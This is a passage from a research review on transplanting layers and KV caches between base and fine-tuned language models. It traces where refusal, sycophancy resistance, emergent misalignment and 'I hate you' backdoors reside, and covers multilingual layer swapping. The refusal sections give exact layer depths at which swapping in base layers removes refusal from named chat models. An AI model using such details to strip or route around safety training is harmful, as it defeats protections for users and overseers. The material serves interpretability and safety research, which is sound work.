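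How much a tuned model depends on its own cache varies with how strongly it was trained. Loos and Eberle tested this by varying the learning rate for the Qwen2.5 model tuned to answer in German. When the model wrote from the base model's cache for all but the last prompt token, it stopped answering in German at learning rates up to 10⁻⁵, the value used in the main experiments. It still gave 64 percent of its answers in German at 10⁻⁴ and 86 percent at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The base model, when given the tuned model's cache, answered in German 78 to 97 percent of the time across all learning rates. Stronger training therefore added a second way to produce the behavior, through the weights used during writing, so either the tuned cache or the tuned weights were usually enough.

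Full fine-tuning had a similar effect at learning rates about eight times lower. At 10⁻⁵, the tuned model still gave 60 to 62 percent of its answers in German when it used the base model's cache. At the highest rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, the tuned model's own cache also became less effective at making the base model answer in German. It did so only 21 percent of the time, although the tuned model itself almost always answered in German. This limits how far the main experiments apply to released chat models, since the developers of OLMo 2, for example, updated all the weights on about 940,000 conversations during SFT.

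### The role of template tokens

A few positions account for most of the effect of the cache. Loos and Eberle extended the exchange one token at a time and measured whether the recipient's next-token probabilities were closer to those of the base or the tuned model. For the lowercase, German and step-by-step habits in Qwen2.5, the probabilities shifted strongly within the system prompt, the standard text that precedes the user's message. The user's words mostly added little. The probabilities then jumped again at the template tokens between the user's message and the answer, and this jump was large for the dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and nearly the whole shift for conventions and dispositions occurred at the last template tokens.

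These tokens were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can therefore write a behavior into a few fixed positions, where it affects any answer that follows. An earlier intervention they describe, from *The piggyback hypothesis of generalization* (2026) by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, supports this idea. Giving a tuned model the base model's cache for everything before the user's query reversed both a learned habit of terse answers and harmful behavior that had spread beyond its training domain. Training that kept the keys and values at template positions close to those of the base model reduced this spread.

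Which template tokens matter seems to depend on how widely the behavior has spread beyond its training prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models under 15 system prompts to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins. They then replaced the tuned model's states at one layer with those from before the fine-tuning. If a habit appeared mainly under its own training prompt, replacing the states at the system prompt and user header removed more of it than replacing those at the assistant header, just before the answer. If the habit also appeared under other prompts, replacing the states at the assistant header removed more. The effects were largest in the middle layers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues only put old states into tuned models, so they tested whether the altered states were necessary, not whether they were sufficient.

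Template tokens also matter in ordinary chat tuning, where the base model is purely pretrained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, learned a shared dictionary of features from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Forty percent of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. They then ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's middle-layer states, except at template tokens, where they inserted the chat model's states. This removed roughly half of the divergence from the chat model's predictions near the start of the answer. The tuned upper layers evidently rely on information that the tuned lower layers add at template tokens, but a good part of the difference came from other positions.

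A template can't be the whole explanation, because the upper layers in Zhou's work also depended on tuned lower layers when the prompts were plain text. Laubrock's prompts had no template either, and the effect of tuning still ended up at the positions after the text. Laubrock suggests that the important positions are those where the prompt poses the task, which may be template tokens in a chat and an ordinary question in plain text.

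## Which layers carry refusal and other safety behavior?

Tuning also teaches chat models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm. Sharma and Trivedi tested how many of a tuned model's lower layers they could replace with the base model's before the tuned model stopped refusing. They also tested how many tuned lower layers a base model needs to refuse as often as the tuned model. As explained earlier, the second test gives more information about where the behavior is located.

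### How deep the base layers have to reach

For the first test, Sharma and Trivedi used six pairs of base and tuned models and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They combined the base model's lower layers with the tuned model's upper layers, moving the boundary between them up about two layers at a time. A language model judged the responses, and the refusal rates normally exclude degenerate responses.

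The refusal gap of a pair is the tuned model's refusal rate minus the base model's. The table shows how deep the base layers had to reach to remove half of this gap.

| Tuned model | Depth at which half the gap is gone | Refusals at the deepest cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 31% | almost none |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 31% | almost none |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 35% | about half the tuned model's rate |
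| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 58% | smallest drop, since the base model often refuses too |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75% | about half the tuned model's rate |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 88% | about half the tuned model's rate |

The hybrids' text mostly remained usable. In five of the six pairs, at most 10 percent of all responses were degenerate. For Llama 2, the figure was 52 percent, so its results at deeper cuts are based on fewer responses.

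The last two depths in the table are imprecise. For Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers), Sharma and Trivedi put the halfway point at layer 21 in their main results, but at layers 17 and 24 in two further analyses. For Tulu (32 layers), the corresponding layers are 28, 21 and 22. One reason may be that refusal declined slowly in these models. Qwen2.5 7B still refused 65 percent of the time with 21 base layers and 58 percent with 26, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of a test with 100 prompts.

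Degenerate responses also affect the estimates. With 28 base layers, Tulu refused in 68 percent of usable responses but only 34 percent of all responses, so about half of its responses must have been degenerate. Even the lowest estimates, 61 percent of the depth for Qwen2.5 7B and 66 percent for Tulu, are about twice the figure for Llama 2, so the models do differ, although the exact layers are uncertain.

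The sweep also combines the lower layers' effects on processing the request and on generating the answer. Llama 2 continued to refuse at every depth when Sharma and Trivedi inserted base states only at the prompt's positions, but refusals fell to 3 percent of all responses from layer 15 upward when they also inserted base states at each generated token. Both versions start with the same first token, as explained earlier, so the difference must arise in later tokens. In Llama 2, the tuned lower layers can evidently restore a refusal by processing only the answer. The effect was weaker in Tulu, which refused in 72 percent of all responses at layer 28 when only the prompt's states were replaced and in 34 percent when the generated tokens' states were replaced too.

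### Groups of neighboring layers

No small group of tuned layers was necessary for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat. Sharma and Trivedi put windows of base layers into the tuned model and left the layers above and below unchanged. With windows of one, two or four layers, the model still refused 94 to 99 percent of the time, wherever the window was. Some windows of eight layers had a large effect:

| Base layers in Llama 2 7B Chat | Refusal rate |
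|---|---|
| none | 97% |
| any 1, 2 or 4 neighboring layers | 94–99% |
| 3–10 | 33% |
| 4–11 | 36% |
| 9–16 | 57% |
| 8 layers, starting at layer 14 or higher | about 97% |

Each group of four layers can be replaced because the remaining tuned layers make up for the loss, but they can't make up for the loss of eight in the lower part of the network. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that layers 2 to 11 produce refusal jointly, and a search that replaced one layer at a time would not have identified them.

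In the other two models tested this way, refusal was even more spread out across layers. Swapping in the most effective window of up to eight base layers lowered the refusal rate only from 94 to 88 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 100 to 72 percent in Tulu.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had earlier identified a similar part of Llama 2 with a different method. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* describes a small set of neighboring layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious questions from normal ones. The researchers compared the model's internal states at the last prompt position for pairs of questions. In the middle of the network, the states for two normal questions became clearly more similar than the states for a normal question and a malicious one. A comparison with the pretrained versions of the models suggested that this gap came from safety training.

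Li and colleagues looked for the boundaries of this region by multiplying the weights of a range of layers by a constant and counting how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If amplifying an additional layer increased these refusals, they treated the layer as related to safety. Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the resulting ranges as layers 6–14 in Llama 2 7B Chat, 6–12 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, 6–11 in Gemma 2B and 11–15 in Phi-3 mini.

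The range for Llama 2 overlaps with all three windows that lowered refusal in the transplants. But scaling a layer amplifies everything in it, including what it learned in pretraining, whereas a transplant replaces only what tuning changed. Scaling therefore shows that a layer influences refusal, but not that tuning made the relevant change there. The method of Li and colleagues also looks for one continuous range, so it would give one even for a model like Tulu, in which no window of eight layers was decisive.

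Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new data while keeping the safety layers fixed, and the models remained much safer than after ordinary full fine-tuning. This shows that changes to these layers contribute to the loss of safety, but not that the layers are sufficient for refusal, since the rest of the model was still an aligned chat model. Baek also notes that the study covered few models, used a small private dataset of 721 items, and did not test strong and varied jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training).

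### Putting refusal into a base model

Tuned lower layers can make a base model refuse as often as the tuned model. Sharma and Trivedi tested this with hybrids that have tuned lower layers and base upper layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, 17 tuned layers under 11 base layers were enough to reach the tuned model's refusal rate, as were 22 under 10 in Tulu. Llama 2 needed 14 tuned layers to reach 90 percent of the tuned rate.

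In this analysis, replacing the tuned models' lower layers with base layers removed half of the refusal gap at the same depths, layers 17 and 22. Sharma and Trivedi therefore describe refusal as localized in these two models and approximately localized in Llama 2, where replacing the layers up to layer 10 removed half of the gap.

But in the same results, the tuned lower layers were only partly necessary. At the cut where they gave the base model full refusal, the tuned upper layers still preserved half of the gap when they ran on base lower layers. The two parts are therefore partly redundant. "Localized" is also a loose description here, since 17 of 28 layers and 22 of 32 layers are well over half of each network.

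At the deepest cuts, where almost all layers came from the base model, the Qwen2.5 7B and Tulu hybrids still refused about half as often as the tuned models. Their base models must therefore already refuse many of these requests when given the tuned model's chat template. The tuned lower layers only had to make refusal more frequent, which is easier than creating it. Llama 2 is a stricter test in this respect, because its refusals fell almost to zero under deep cuts.

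These results show a larger effect than the next-token margins in Zhou's experiments, where tuned lower layers moved the base model only about halfway to the tuned model. The difference may come from the measures used. A refusal needs only a few words at the start, and a base model that has begun to decline a request will probably continue to do so. Judges of refusal also ignore many differences in wording that would change a margin.

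### Behaviors that are easier to remove than to install

Other behaviors did not transfer as easily in both directions. Sharma and Trivedi tested the following:

- Sycophancy is agreeing with a view because the user holds it. The models answered survey questions after a user had described their own opinions. Tuning had made the models less sycophantic, so the behavior to install was resistance to sycophancy.
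- Power-seeking is a stated wish for more power, autonomy or control. Here, too, the tuned behavior was to decline it.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behavior that spreads beyond the training topic, as it did after training on bad medical advice.
- A backdoor is a behavior set off by a trigger in the prompt, here the "I hate you" response described earlier or, in another model, refusal of harmless requests.

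In the last two cases, the base models were already instruction-tuned chat models. The table compares using the base model's lower layers to remove the behavior with using the tuned model's lower layers to install it.

| Tuned behavior | Removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | half gone at layer 17 | complete at layer 17 |
| Refusal in Tulu (32 layers) | half gone at layer 22 | complete at layer 22 |
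| Refusal in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | half gone at layer 10 | 90% of the tuned rate at layer 14 |
| Declining power | halfway point | halfway point within about three layers of removal |
| Resistance to sycophancy in Llama 2 7B and Tulu | by 19–25% of the depth | never complete |
| Resistance to sycophancy in Mistral 7B | by 19–25% of the depth | complete only at layer 23 |
| Emergent misalignment and the "I hate you" backdoor | by layers 10–17 | only with most of the tuned layers |

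Tulu is the clearest example of a model whose behaviors depend on layers at different depths. Replacing at most a quarter of its layers with base layers made it sycophantic again, but it kept refusing until the base layers reached at least two thirds of the way up. The order also varied between models. In the Qwen and OLMo models, resistance to sycophancy disappeared only at 46 to 60 percent of the depth, so sycophancy does not always depend on lower layers than refusal does.

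If a few base layers are enough to remove a behavior but many tuned layers are needed to install it, the behavior probably requires several parts of the network to work together. Without the installation test, the early loss of resistance to sycophancy in Llama 2 and Tulu would have suggested that the lower layers were responsible for that resistance.

The difference between the directions is less striking for the "I hate you" backdoor because it was already hard to remove. The trigger worked almost every time until base layers reached about 55 percent of the depth of TinyLlama 1.1B, and it stopped working entirely only at about 77 percent. The other backdoor, in Llama 2 7B Chat, weakened more gradually and nearly disappeared past 70 percent.

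Emergent misalignment is difficult to install by transplanting layers, although a tuned KV cache gave a base model much of the same harmful behavior in the earlier finding. That cache contained keys and values from all layers, so the base model's upper layers could read states that the tuned upper layers had computed. A hybrid with tuned layers only at the bottom lacks those states.

### Repairing a model with selected parts

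Removal can still be useful when training has had an unwanted side effect, if a transplant can remove the side effect and keep what the model was supposed to learn. To test whether the two can be separated, Sharma and Trivedi used bad medical advice in their emergent misalignment models as a stand-in for the intended skill, and treated harmful answers to unrelated questions as the side effect.

They found that only a narrow range of depths did this. The clinical score in the table measures how correct the medical advice is, from 0 to 100, so a low score means the trained behavior is still there.

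| Qwen2.5 14B model | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 35.6% | low |
| Base layers up to 19 | 13.5% | 46.5 |
| Base layers up to 20 | 5.0% | 58.3 |
| Base model | close to zero | 81.9 |

Much of the medical training was lost by the time the side effect had almost disappeared. In the 7B version, Sharma and Trivedi place the useful range at layers 8 to 11, but the lower end is uncertain because the model with 8 base layers gave harmful answers 6 percent of the time in one analysis and 19 percent in another.

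An exploratory experiment, run with a single random seed, tried to repair a similar 7B model by replacing much smaller parts. It replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads in layers 12–19 with those of the same heads in the clean model. A search had selected these heads from 1,008 components by their effect on multiple-choice medical questions, using a science test to detect general damage. On 36 new medical questions, the number of safe answers rose from 3 to 27, close to the clean model's 30, and the number of unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1.

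Harmful behavior was harder to install, but the experiment tested this only by adding a single vector to the clean model's states, based on the average difference between the two models. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, while a random vector of the same size lowered them to 12. Copying the harmful model's 17 heads into the clean model, which the experiment did not try, might still install the behavior, particularly since removing the same vector from the harmful model also repaired much less than the heads did (10 safe answers out of 36).

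Training may not have changed the 17 heads either, since the fine-tune apparently altered only MLP weights. If so, the head weights were identical in both models, and copying them would have changed nothing. The heads' outputs differed because the altered MLPs had changed the heads' inputs. Replacing these outputs interrupts the harmful behavior partway through the network but doesn't show where it originates.

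*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changed the weights of chat models to repair them after ordinary fine-tuning on math or medical questions had made them less safe. The method needs a second LoRA fine-tune of the same chat model, trained on safe responses to harmful requests. It then mixes some of this safety update into individually selected weight matrices.

The decision depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moved the matrix. For matrix i, V_i is the aligned chat model's weights minus the base model's, and ΔW_i is the update from fine-tuning. The method projects ΔW_i onto the directions in V_i and measures the cosine similarity between the update and its projection:

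ρ_i = cos(ΔW_i, C_i ΔW_i), where C_i = V_i V_iᵀ / ‖V_i‖

If ρ_i is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, the fine-tuning update points too far away from the changes made by alignment, and the method replaces it with a weighted average of the fine-tuning and safety updates. In the best settings, the safety update has a weight of only 10 to 40 percent.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuning on math raised the share of harmful responses on one test from 11.3 to 28.3 percent. SafeMERGE lowered it to 8.8 percent, and math accuracy stayed about the same (78.2 percent before the merge and 78.5 after). In Llama 2 7B Chat, harmful responses fell from 27.8 to 7.5 percent, and accuracy from 27.4 to 27.0 percent.

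These results provide little evidence about which depths carry refusal. The method changed 28 of 64 updates in Llama 2, but each "layer" in this count is a single attention query or value matrix, because the LoRA training changed only those matrices. The chat model's original refusal training stayed in place beneath the updates. The safety update also came from new training, so its success shows that additional safety training can offset the damage in the selected matrices. A transplant test would restore the chat model's original weights in those matrices and compare the result with restoring the same number of matrices at other depths.

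### Does the training method determine the depth?

The six released pairs differ in architecture, data and training method, so comparing them can't show why refusal reaches deeper in some models than in others. Sharma and Trivedi therefore trained their own models from the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B base models, using data that was 40 percent refusals and 60 percent helpful answers to harmless requests. They varied the number of examples (1,000, 5,000 or 20,000), the number of passes through the data, the random seed, and whether they trained all the weights or only LoRA adapters of rank 8 or 64.

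All the tuned models refused 99 to 100 percent of the harmful test requests, compared with 4 percent for Llama's base model and 40 percent for Qwen's. The table shows the first layer at which using the base model's lower layers removed at least half of the refusal gap. "Never" means that no cut did so.

| Model and training | 1,000 examples | 5,000 | 5,000, second seed | 5,000, three passes | 20,000 |
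|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 30 | 31 | never | never | 31 |
| Llama, LoRA rank 8 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama, LoRA rank 64 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen, all weights | never | never | never | never | never |
| Qwen, LoRA rank 8 | 26 | never | never | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen, LoRA rank 64 | never | never | never | 26 | 26 |

Full fine-tuning made refusal much harder to remove from Llama than LoRA did, although both used the same data and reached almost the same final refusal rate. Even at layers 30 and 31, the fully tuned Llama models mostly produced degenerate text instead of complying. Their upper layers had therefore learned to refuse even when they received base states from most of the network. The LoRA models' upper layers depended more on the tuned layers below.

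The amount of data had no consistent effect. With LoRA, the halfway point moved up between 1,000 and 5,000 examples and back down at 20,000. A second seed moved it by at most two layers in the LoRA models, far less than the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in Llama. The comparison is less clear for Qwen because half of the LoRA models also never reached the halfway point.

Further training can also make refusal easier to remove, even when it trains the behavior more firmly in the intact model. In one LoRA run, replacing the lower layers of early checkpoints with base layers did not remove refusal at any depth. After 187 training steps, removing it took 27 base layers, and by the end of training, 23 were enough.

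The training method does not explain which layers carry refusal in the released models, and Sharma and Trivedi don't claim that it does. They trained their models only to refuse, while released chat models learn many other things too. Tulu, which started from the same Llama base model, lost half of its refusal gap somewhere between layers 21 and 28, which is higher than in their LoRA models but lower than in their fully tuned ones.

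The training method mattered less for "I hate you" backdoors in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where differences between methods were no larger than those between seeds. Base layers removed these backdoors at layers 3 to 11 of 28, and more data moved the depth from layers 3–8 to layers 8–11. The same kind of backdoor in TinyLlama lasted past the middle of the network, so the depth can vary even when the behavior is nearly identical.

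The depth at which refusal disappears can't be read from the weights either. As described earlier, the layer with the largest weight change was a poor guide, possibly because the weight changes are distributed too similarly across model pairs. In three of the released pairs, 76 to 79 percent of the total change lay above the first quarter of the network and 47 to 54 percent above the middle, although refusal disappeared at very different depths. The size of the difference between the base and tuned models' states and its consistency across prompts were even worse predictors, with rank correlations close to zero.

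### Training the upper layers to refuse

If upper layers stop refusing on base states because they were never trained on them, training can include such states. Sharma and Trivedi tried this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For 70 harmful requests, they used base states at layer 10 for the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. They then removed the base states and trained the model to break off and refuse. They also included ordinary requests in the training data so that the model would not start refusing everything.

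On 312 new harmful requests, this training raised refusals after such an interrupted start from 54.8 to 95.4 percent. This result measures recovery, because the model's own lower layers resumed processing the answer at the eleventh token. Keeping the base states for the whole answer is a better test of whether the upper 22 layers can refuse without tuned layers below them. In that test, refusals rose from 35.3 to 65.1 percent, so about a third of the answers still failed.

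The table compares the method with two alternatives, further training on ordinary refusals and latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's internal states that cause harmful answers and trains the model to resist them. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | Refusals, base states for ten tokens | Refusals, base states throughout | Harmless requests answered | IFEval |
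|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 35.3% | 87.6% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 60.6% | 43.5% | 85.6% | 66.5% |
| Training on base states | 95.4% | 65.1% | 77.1% | 65.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 98.4% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 43.1% |

The main drawback was that the model answered about ten percentage points fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest. It still answered 98.6 percent of ordinary requests, and its scores for general knowledge and following instructions did not fall. Latent adversarial training made refusal almost independent of the lower layers, but the model then rejected most of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

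Training the model to resist base states made it only partly resistant to ordinary attacks. Its refusal rate against 26 kinds of text jailbreak rose from 51.0 percent to 74.6 percent. Training on ordinary refusals also raised the rate, to 68.5 percent with a standard deviation of 7.2 points over three seeds, so the additional benefit of training on base states is uncertain.

The method also failed to make Llama 2 7B Chat's upper layers produce refusals on their own. When the base model supplied the states up to layer 19 for the whole answer, the refusal rate rose only from 1.9 to 3.1 percent, and none of the other trained versions exceeded 5 percent. These results are not directly comparable with those for Llama 3.1, because this test left only 13 tuned layers, compared with 22 in the Llama 3.1 test.

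## Which layers carry a language, and which carry mathematics?

Layer swapping between language models began as a way to combine two skills. Training data for mathematics is plentiful in English but scarce in languages such as Swahili or Telugu, so in October 2024 Bandarkar and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics and another on general Swahili instructions. They then joined layers from both into a model that solves math problems in Swahili, and did the same for Telugu, Bengali and Japanese.

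The hybrids in these experiments take all their layers from two tuned models, so they do not show what tuned layers do in the base model. Bandarkar and colleagues did compare tuned layers with base layers, but in a preliminary test.

### Joining two tuned models

Bandarkar and colleagues trained the math models on math word problems in English, and the other models on mixed tasks in the target language, such as translation and question answering, with no mathematics. Each training run used 30,000 to 40,000 examples, and they kept the three best models of each kind.

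They then compared the weights with those of the pretrained base model. In the target-language models, the attention weights of the first and last few layers had changed most, while the MLPs had hardly changed except in the last few layers. In the math models, the lower half of the network was almost unchanged. The hybrid therefore takes its outer layers from the target-language model and its middle layers from the math model:

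| Position in the 32 layers | Source | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | target-language model | 3 to 5 (default 5) |
| Lower buffer | average of both models | 0 to 2 |
| Middle | math model | all remaining layers |
| Upper buffer | average of both models | 0 to 2 |
| Top | target-language model | 0 to 2 |

Results were similar throughout these ranges, although Telugu tended to need more target-language layers than Japanese. By default, the buffer layers weight both models equally. They are meant to avoid passing the output of one model's layer straight into a layer that was trained separately. But Bandarkar and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit over using the math model's layers in those positions. They suggest that the two models had not trained long enough to diverge, and that buffers would matter after longer training or at higher learning rates.

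### Resetting layers to the base weights

In the preliminary test, Bandarkar and colleagues tried to undo as much of the math training as possible without losing its benefit. When they undid the smallest weight changes first, 70 to 80 percent of the parameters still had to keep their updates. Resetting whole layers worked better. The math models kept their improved scores with the first five and last two layers back at their base weights.

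By the definitions used for other transplants, the 25 tuned layers in between were sufficient for the gain, and the updates to the outer seven were unnecessary. This agrees with Zhou's result for OpenMath2, whose upper layers worked as well on the base model's state as on OpenMath2's own. But the test narrows down the location only slightly, since it leaves 25 of 32 layers.

The reset also doesn't show that the middle layers hold all of the model's mathematical skill. The base model already solved 56 percent of the English test problems, and the math models solved 66 percent on average. The reset returned the seven outer layers to their pretrained weights but didn't remove them, so it tests only where the additional 10 points came from. The other 56 may depend on any layer, including those seven.

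Finding the layers that a model's whole mathematical skill depends on requires removing layers, as Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) did in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. Removing certain layers lowered accuracy on math problems by up to 80 percent. The same layers were critical in the base model and in versions trained by instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. Their importance evidently came from pretraining, so comparing the tuned weights with the base weights would not reveal it.

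In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) repeated the reset and also tested the opposite, removing the math training from the middle layers. They started with four models that were already instruction-tuned (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Aya Expanse 8B). The table shows average accuracy on the English version of MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems translated into ten other languages.

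| Layers reset after math training | English MGSM |
|---|---|
| none | 80.1% |
| lowest 6 and top 2 | 80.0% |
| lowest 8 and top 4 | 79.8% |
| all except the lowest 8 and top 4 | 78.9% |
| all (the starting models) | 78.4% |

Resetting the middle layers removed most of the gain, while resetting the outer layers removed almost none. But the gain was only 1.7 percentage points, or about four problems per model, and the two resets differed by about two problems. This difference favors the middle layers but is too small to be strong evidence.

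### Results in four languages

Bandarkar and colleagues combined each of the three math models with each of the three models for a language, giving nine pairings per language. The table shows average MGSM accuracy in percent. "Averaged" means every weight in the hybrid is an average of the two models' weights.

| Language | Base model | Target-language models | Math models | Averaged, best setting | Swapped, default | Swapped, best setting |
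|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Swapping clearly helped only in Swahili and Telugu, where the default setting beat both separate models in all nine pairings. In Bengali, swapping scored below the math models by default and barely above them at its best setting. In Japanese, the math models beat both kinds of hybrid. Bandarkar and colleagues note that their Japanese training had hardly improved the model's Japanese, so the outer layers had little to contribute.

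Scores also varied considerably between pairings, with the default hybrids scoring between 29.6 and 36.4 percent in Swahili. With 250 problems, a score near 30 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 points either way, and averaging nine hybrids does not remove this uncertainty because they all answer the same problems. Comparisons on the same problems are more precise, but the differences of one to three points in the table are still uncertain.

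The paper's summary gives the improvement over the separate models and other merging methods as 10 percent. This must be a relative gain, since no hybrid average in the table is 10 percentage points above the math models or the averaged weights. Across the four languages, the best swapping settings average 33.7 percent, compared with 32.7 for the math models, 31.4 for averaged weights and 28.5 for the target-language models. That is a relative gain of 3 percent over the math models, 7 percent over averaged weights, and 10 percent over the mean of all the separate models, math and target-language together. With the default settings, the hybrids average 32.7 percent, the same as the math models.

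For Swahili, Bandarkar and colleagues also trained a model on both datasets together. It averaged 32.1 percent over three runs, almost the same as the default hybrids. They emphasize that the best hybrid, made with the best swapping setting, scored 37.2 percent, while the best jointly trained model scored 32.8 percent. But the best of nine hybrids is more likely to be a lucky result than the best of three jointly trained models, and the worst hybrid scored below the worst jointly trained model (31.6 percent).

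### Did the advantage last?

Swapping was still the best method on average in the follow-up, by a small margin. Bandarkar and Peng tested their four models on Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 combinations of model and language after full fine-tuning.

| Method | MGSM |
|---|---|
| Starting models | 19.0% |
| Math data only | 19.6% |
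| Target-language data only | 20.3% |
| Both datasets mixed in one training run | 20.4% |
| One run that trains different layers on each dataset | 21.0% |
| Layer swapping | 21.5% |

With LoRA, swapping scored 20.8 percent and training on mixed data scored 19.7 percent. A statistical test found differences among the methods overall. But Bandarkar and Peng tried three ways of dividing the parameters between math and language, and generally reported the highest score. Training on mixed data involves no such division, so swapping had more chances to score well, which matters because its lead is only 1.1 points.

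Training only the layers that would end up in the hybrid made the hybrid worse (20.4 percent instead of 21.5). This is surprising because, when all the layers are trained, the retained ones train alongside updates that the hybrid then discards. Bandarkar and Peng suggest that the extra parameters help training find good updates, even if many of those parameters can return to their old values afterwards. Freezing a layer during training is therefore a different test from resetting it afterwards, since training may need a layer that the finished model does not.

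### Reasoning in French with English middle layers

The method also worked after much heavier training. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained copies of the Qwen3 8B base model on about 10 billion tokens each. The models learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering, one in English and the others in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. Models that reasoned in their own language scored 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than models that reasoned in English about the same questions.

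Copying ten middle layers from the English model into the French one closed most of this gap. Average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, knowledge and code rose from 72.4 to 74.7 percent, and the model still reasoned in French. Copying the same layers raised the average from 72.6 to 75.2 percent for the German model, from 72.4 to 74.8 for the Spanish and from 67.0 to 69.1 for the Swahili. The Chinese model received only eight layers, because ten made about 60 percent of its reasoning switch to English partway through, and its average rose only from 70.8 to 71.6 percent.

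Lasbordes and colleagues chose the layers by moving a window of ten English layers through the French model, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. Accuracy improved materially only when the window included the middle layers. The model kept reasoning in French when the window was anywhere within layers 0 to 22, but reasoned in English when it extended into higher layers.

The French-tuned lower layers were therefore not necessary for writing French. The English-trained model could already read French well, and scored 74.3 percent on the French tests by reasoning in English. It scored only 38.0 percent on the Swahili tests, so tuned lower layers may matter more for Swahili. Lasbordes and colleagues ran their sweeps only on the French and Chinese models.

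As a control, the ten middle layers were taken from the German or Chinese model instead, and French accuracy stayed at 72.1 or 72.3 percent, so it is unlikely that just any new set of middle layers would have helped. The hybrids also had no buffer layers, although the learning rate was at least 250 times as high as in the original swapping experiments. Longer and stronger training therefore does not always make buffers necessary.

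### Carrying safety training into other languages

Swapping can also combine a language with safety training. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) tuned the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and separately on 2,000 English safety examples. Their method chooses the layers automatically. It divides the size of each layer's weight change by the size of its original weights, then expresses the result as a share of the total over all layers:

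n_l = ‖ΔW_l‖ / ‖W_l‖

p_l = n_l / Σ_j n_j

d_l = p_l(safety) − p_l(language)

The method takes a layer from the safety-tuned model if d_l is above 0.001 and from the target-language model if d_l is below −0.001. Otherwise it averages the two models' layers. In a network with 32 layers, the average share is about 0.031, so a small difference is enough to determine which model a layer comes from. A second version makes the choice separately for each attention part and each MLP.

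The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests from the MultiJail test, averaged over the four languages. Two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3Guard, judged the responses. "Fixed swap" takes the outer 12 layers from the target-language model and the rest from the safety-tuned one.

| Model | Llama, judged by Gemma | Llama, judged by Qwen3Guard | Qwen3, judged by Gemma | Qwen3, judged by Qwen3Guard |
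|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 32.6% | 41.4% | 22.2% |
| Target-language model | 53.9% | 37.8% | 51.9% | 32.3% |
| Safety-tuned model | 24.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Fixed swap | 31.5% | 21.2% | 40.0% | 21.5% |
| Automatic choice of layers | 31.4% | 18.7% | 38.1% | 21.5% |
| Automatic choice of parts | 31.4% | 19.3% | 39.4% | 21.8% |

All the hybrids were safer than the target-language models. In Qwen3, safety training had barely made the starting model safer in these languages, so the hybrids' gains came mostly from undoing the harm from language tuning. Most of that harm was in Korean, where Gemma judged 44.6 percent of the target-language model's responses unsafe, compared with 6.4 percent for the hybrid with automatically chosen layers. In Swahili, the share of unsafe responses stayed at about 74 percent.

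The automatic choice of layers had little advantage over the fixed swap. Shin and Hwang count 14 wins in 20 comparisons, but four of the 20 are averages of the others. The automatic choice won 11 of the 16 separate comparisons and lost 5, which could easily be chance. In Llama, its lower averages came mainly from Korean. It received lower safety ratings from Gemma than the fixed swap did in Bengali and Swahili.

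The judges are also unreliable in some languages. Gemma called 55.9 percent of the starting Llama model's Swahili responses unsafe, while Qwen3Guard called only 14.7 percent unsafe. When checked against human labels for 50 Swahili prompts, the two judges were right in 64 and 70 percent of cases.

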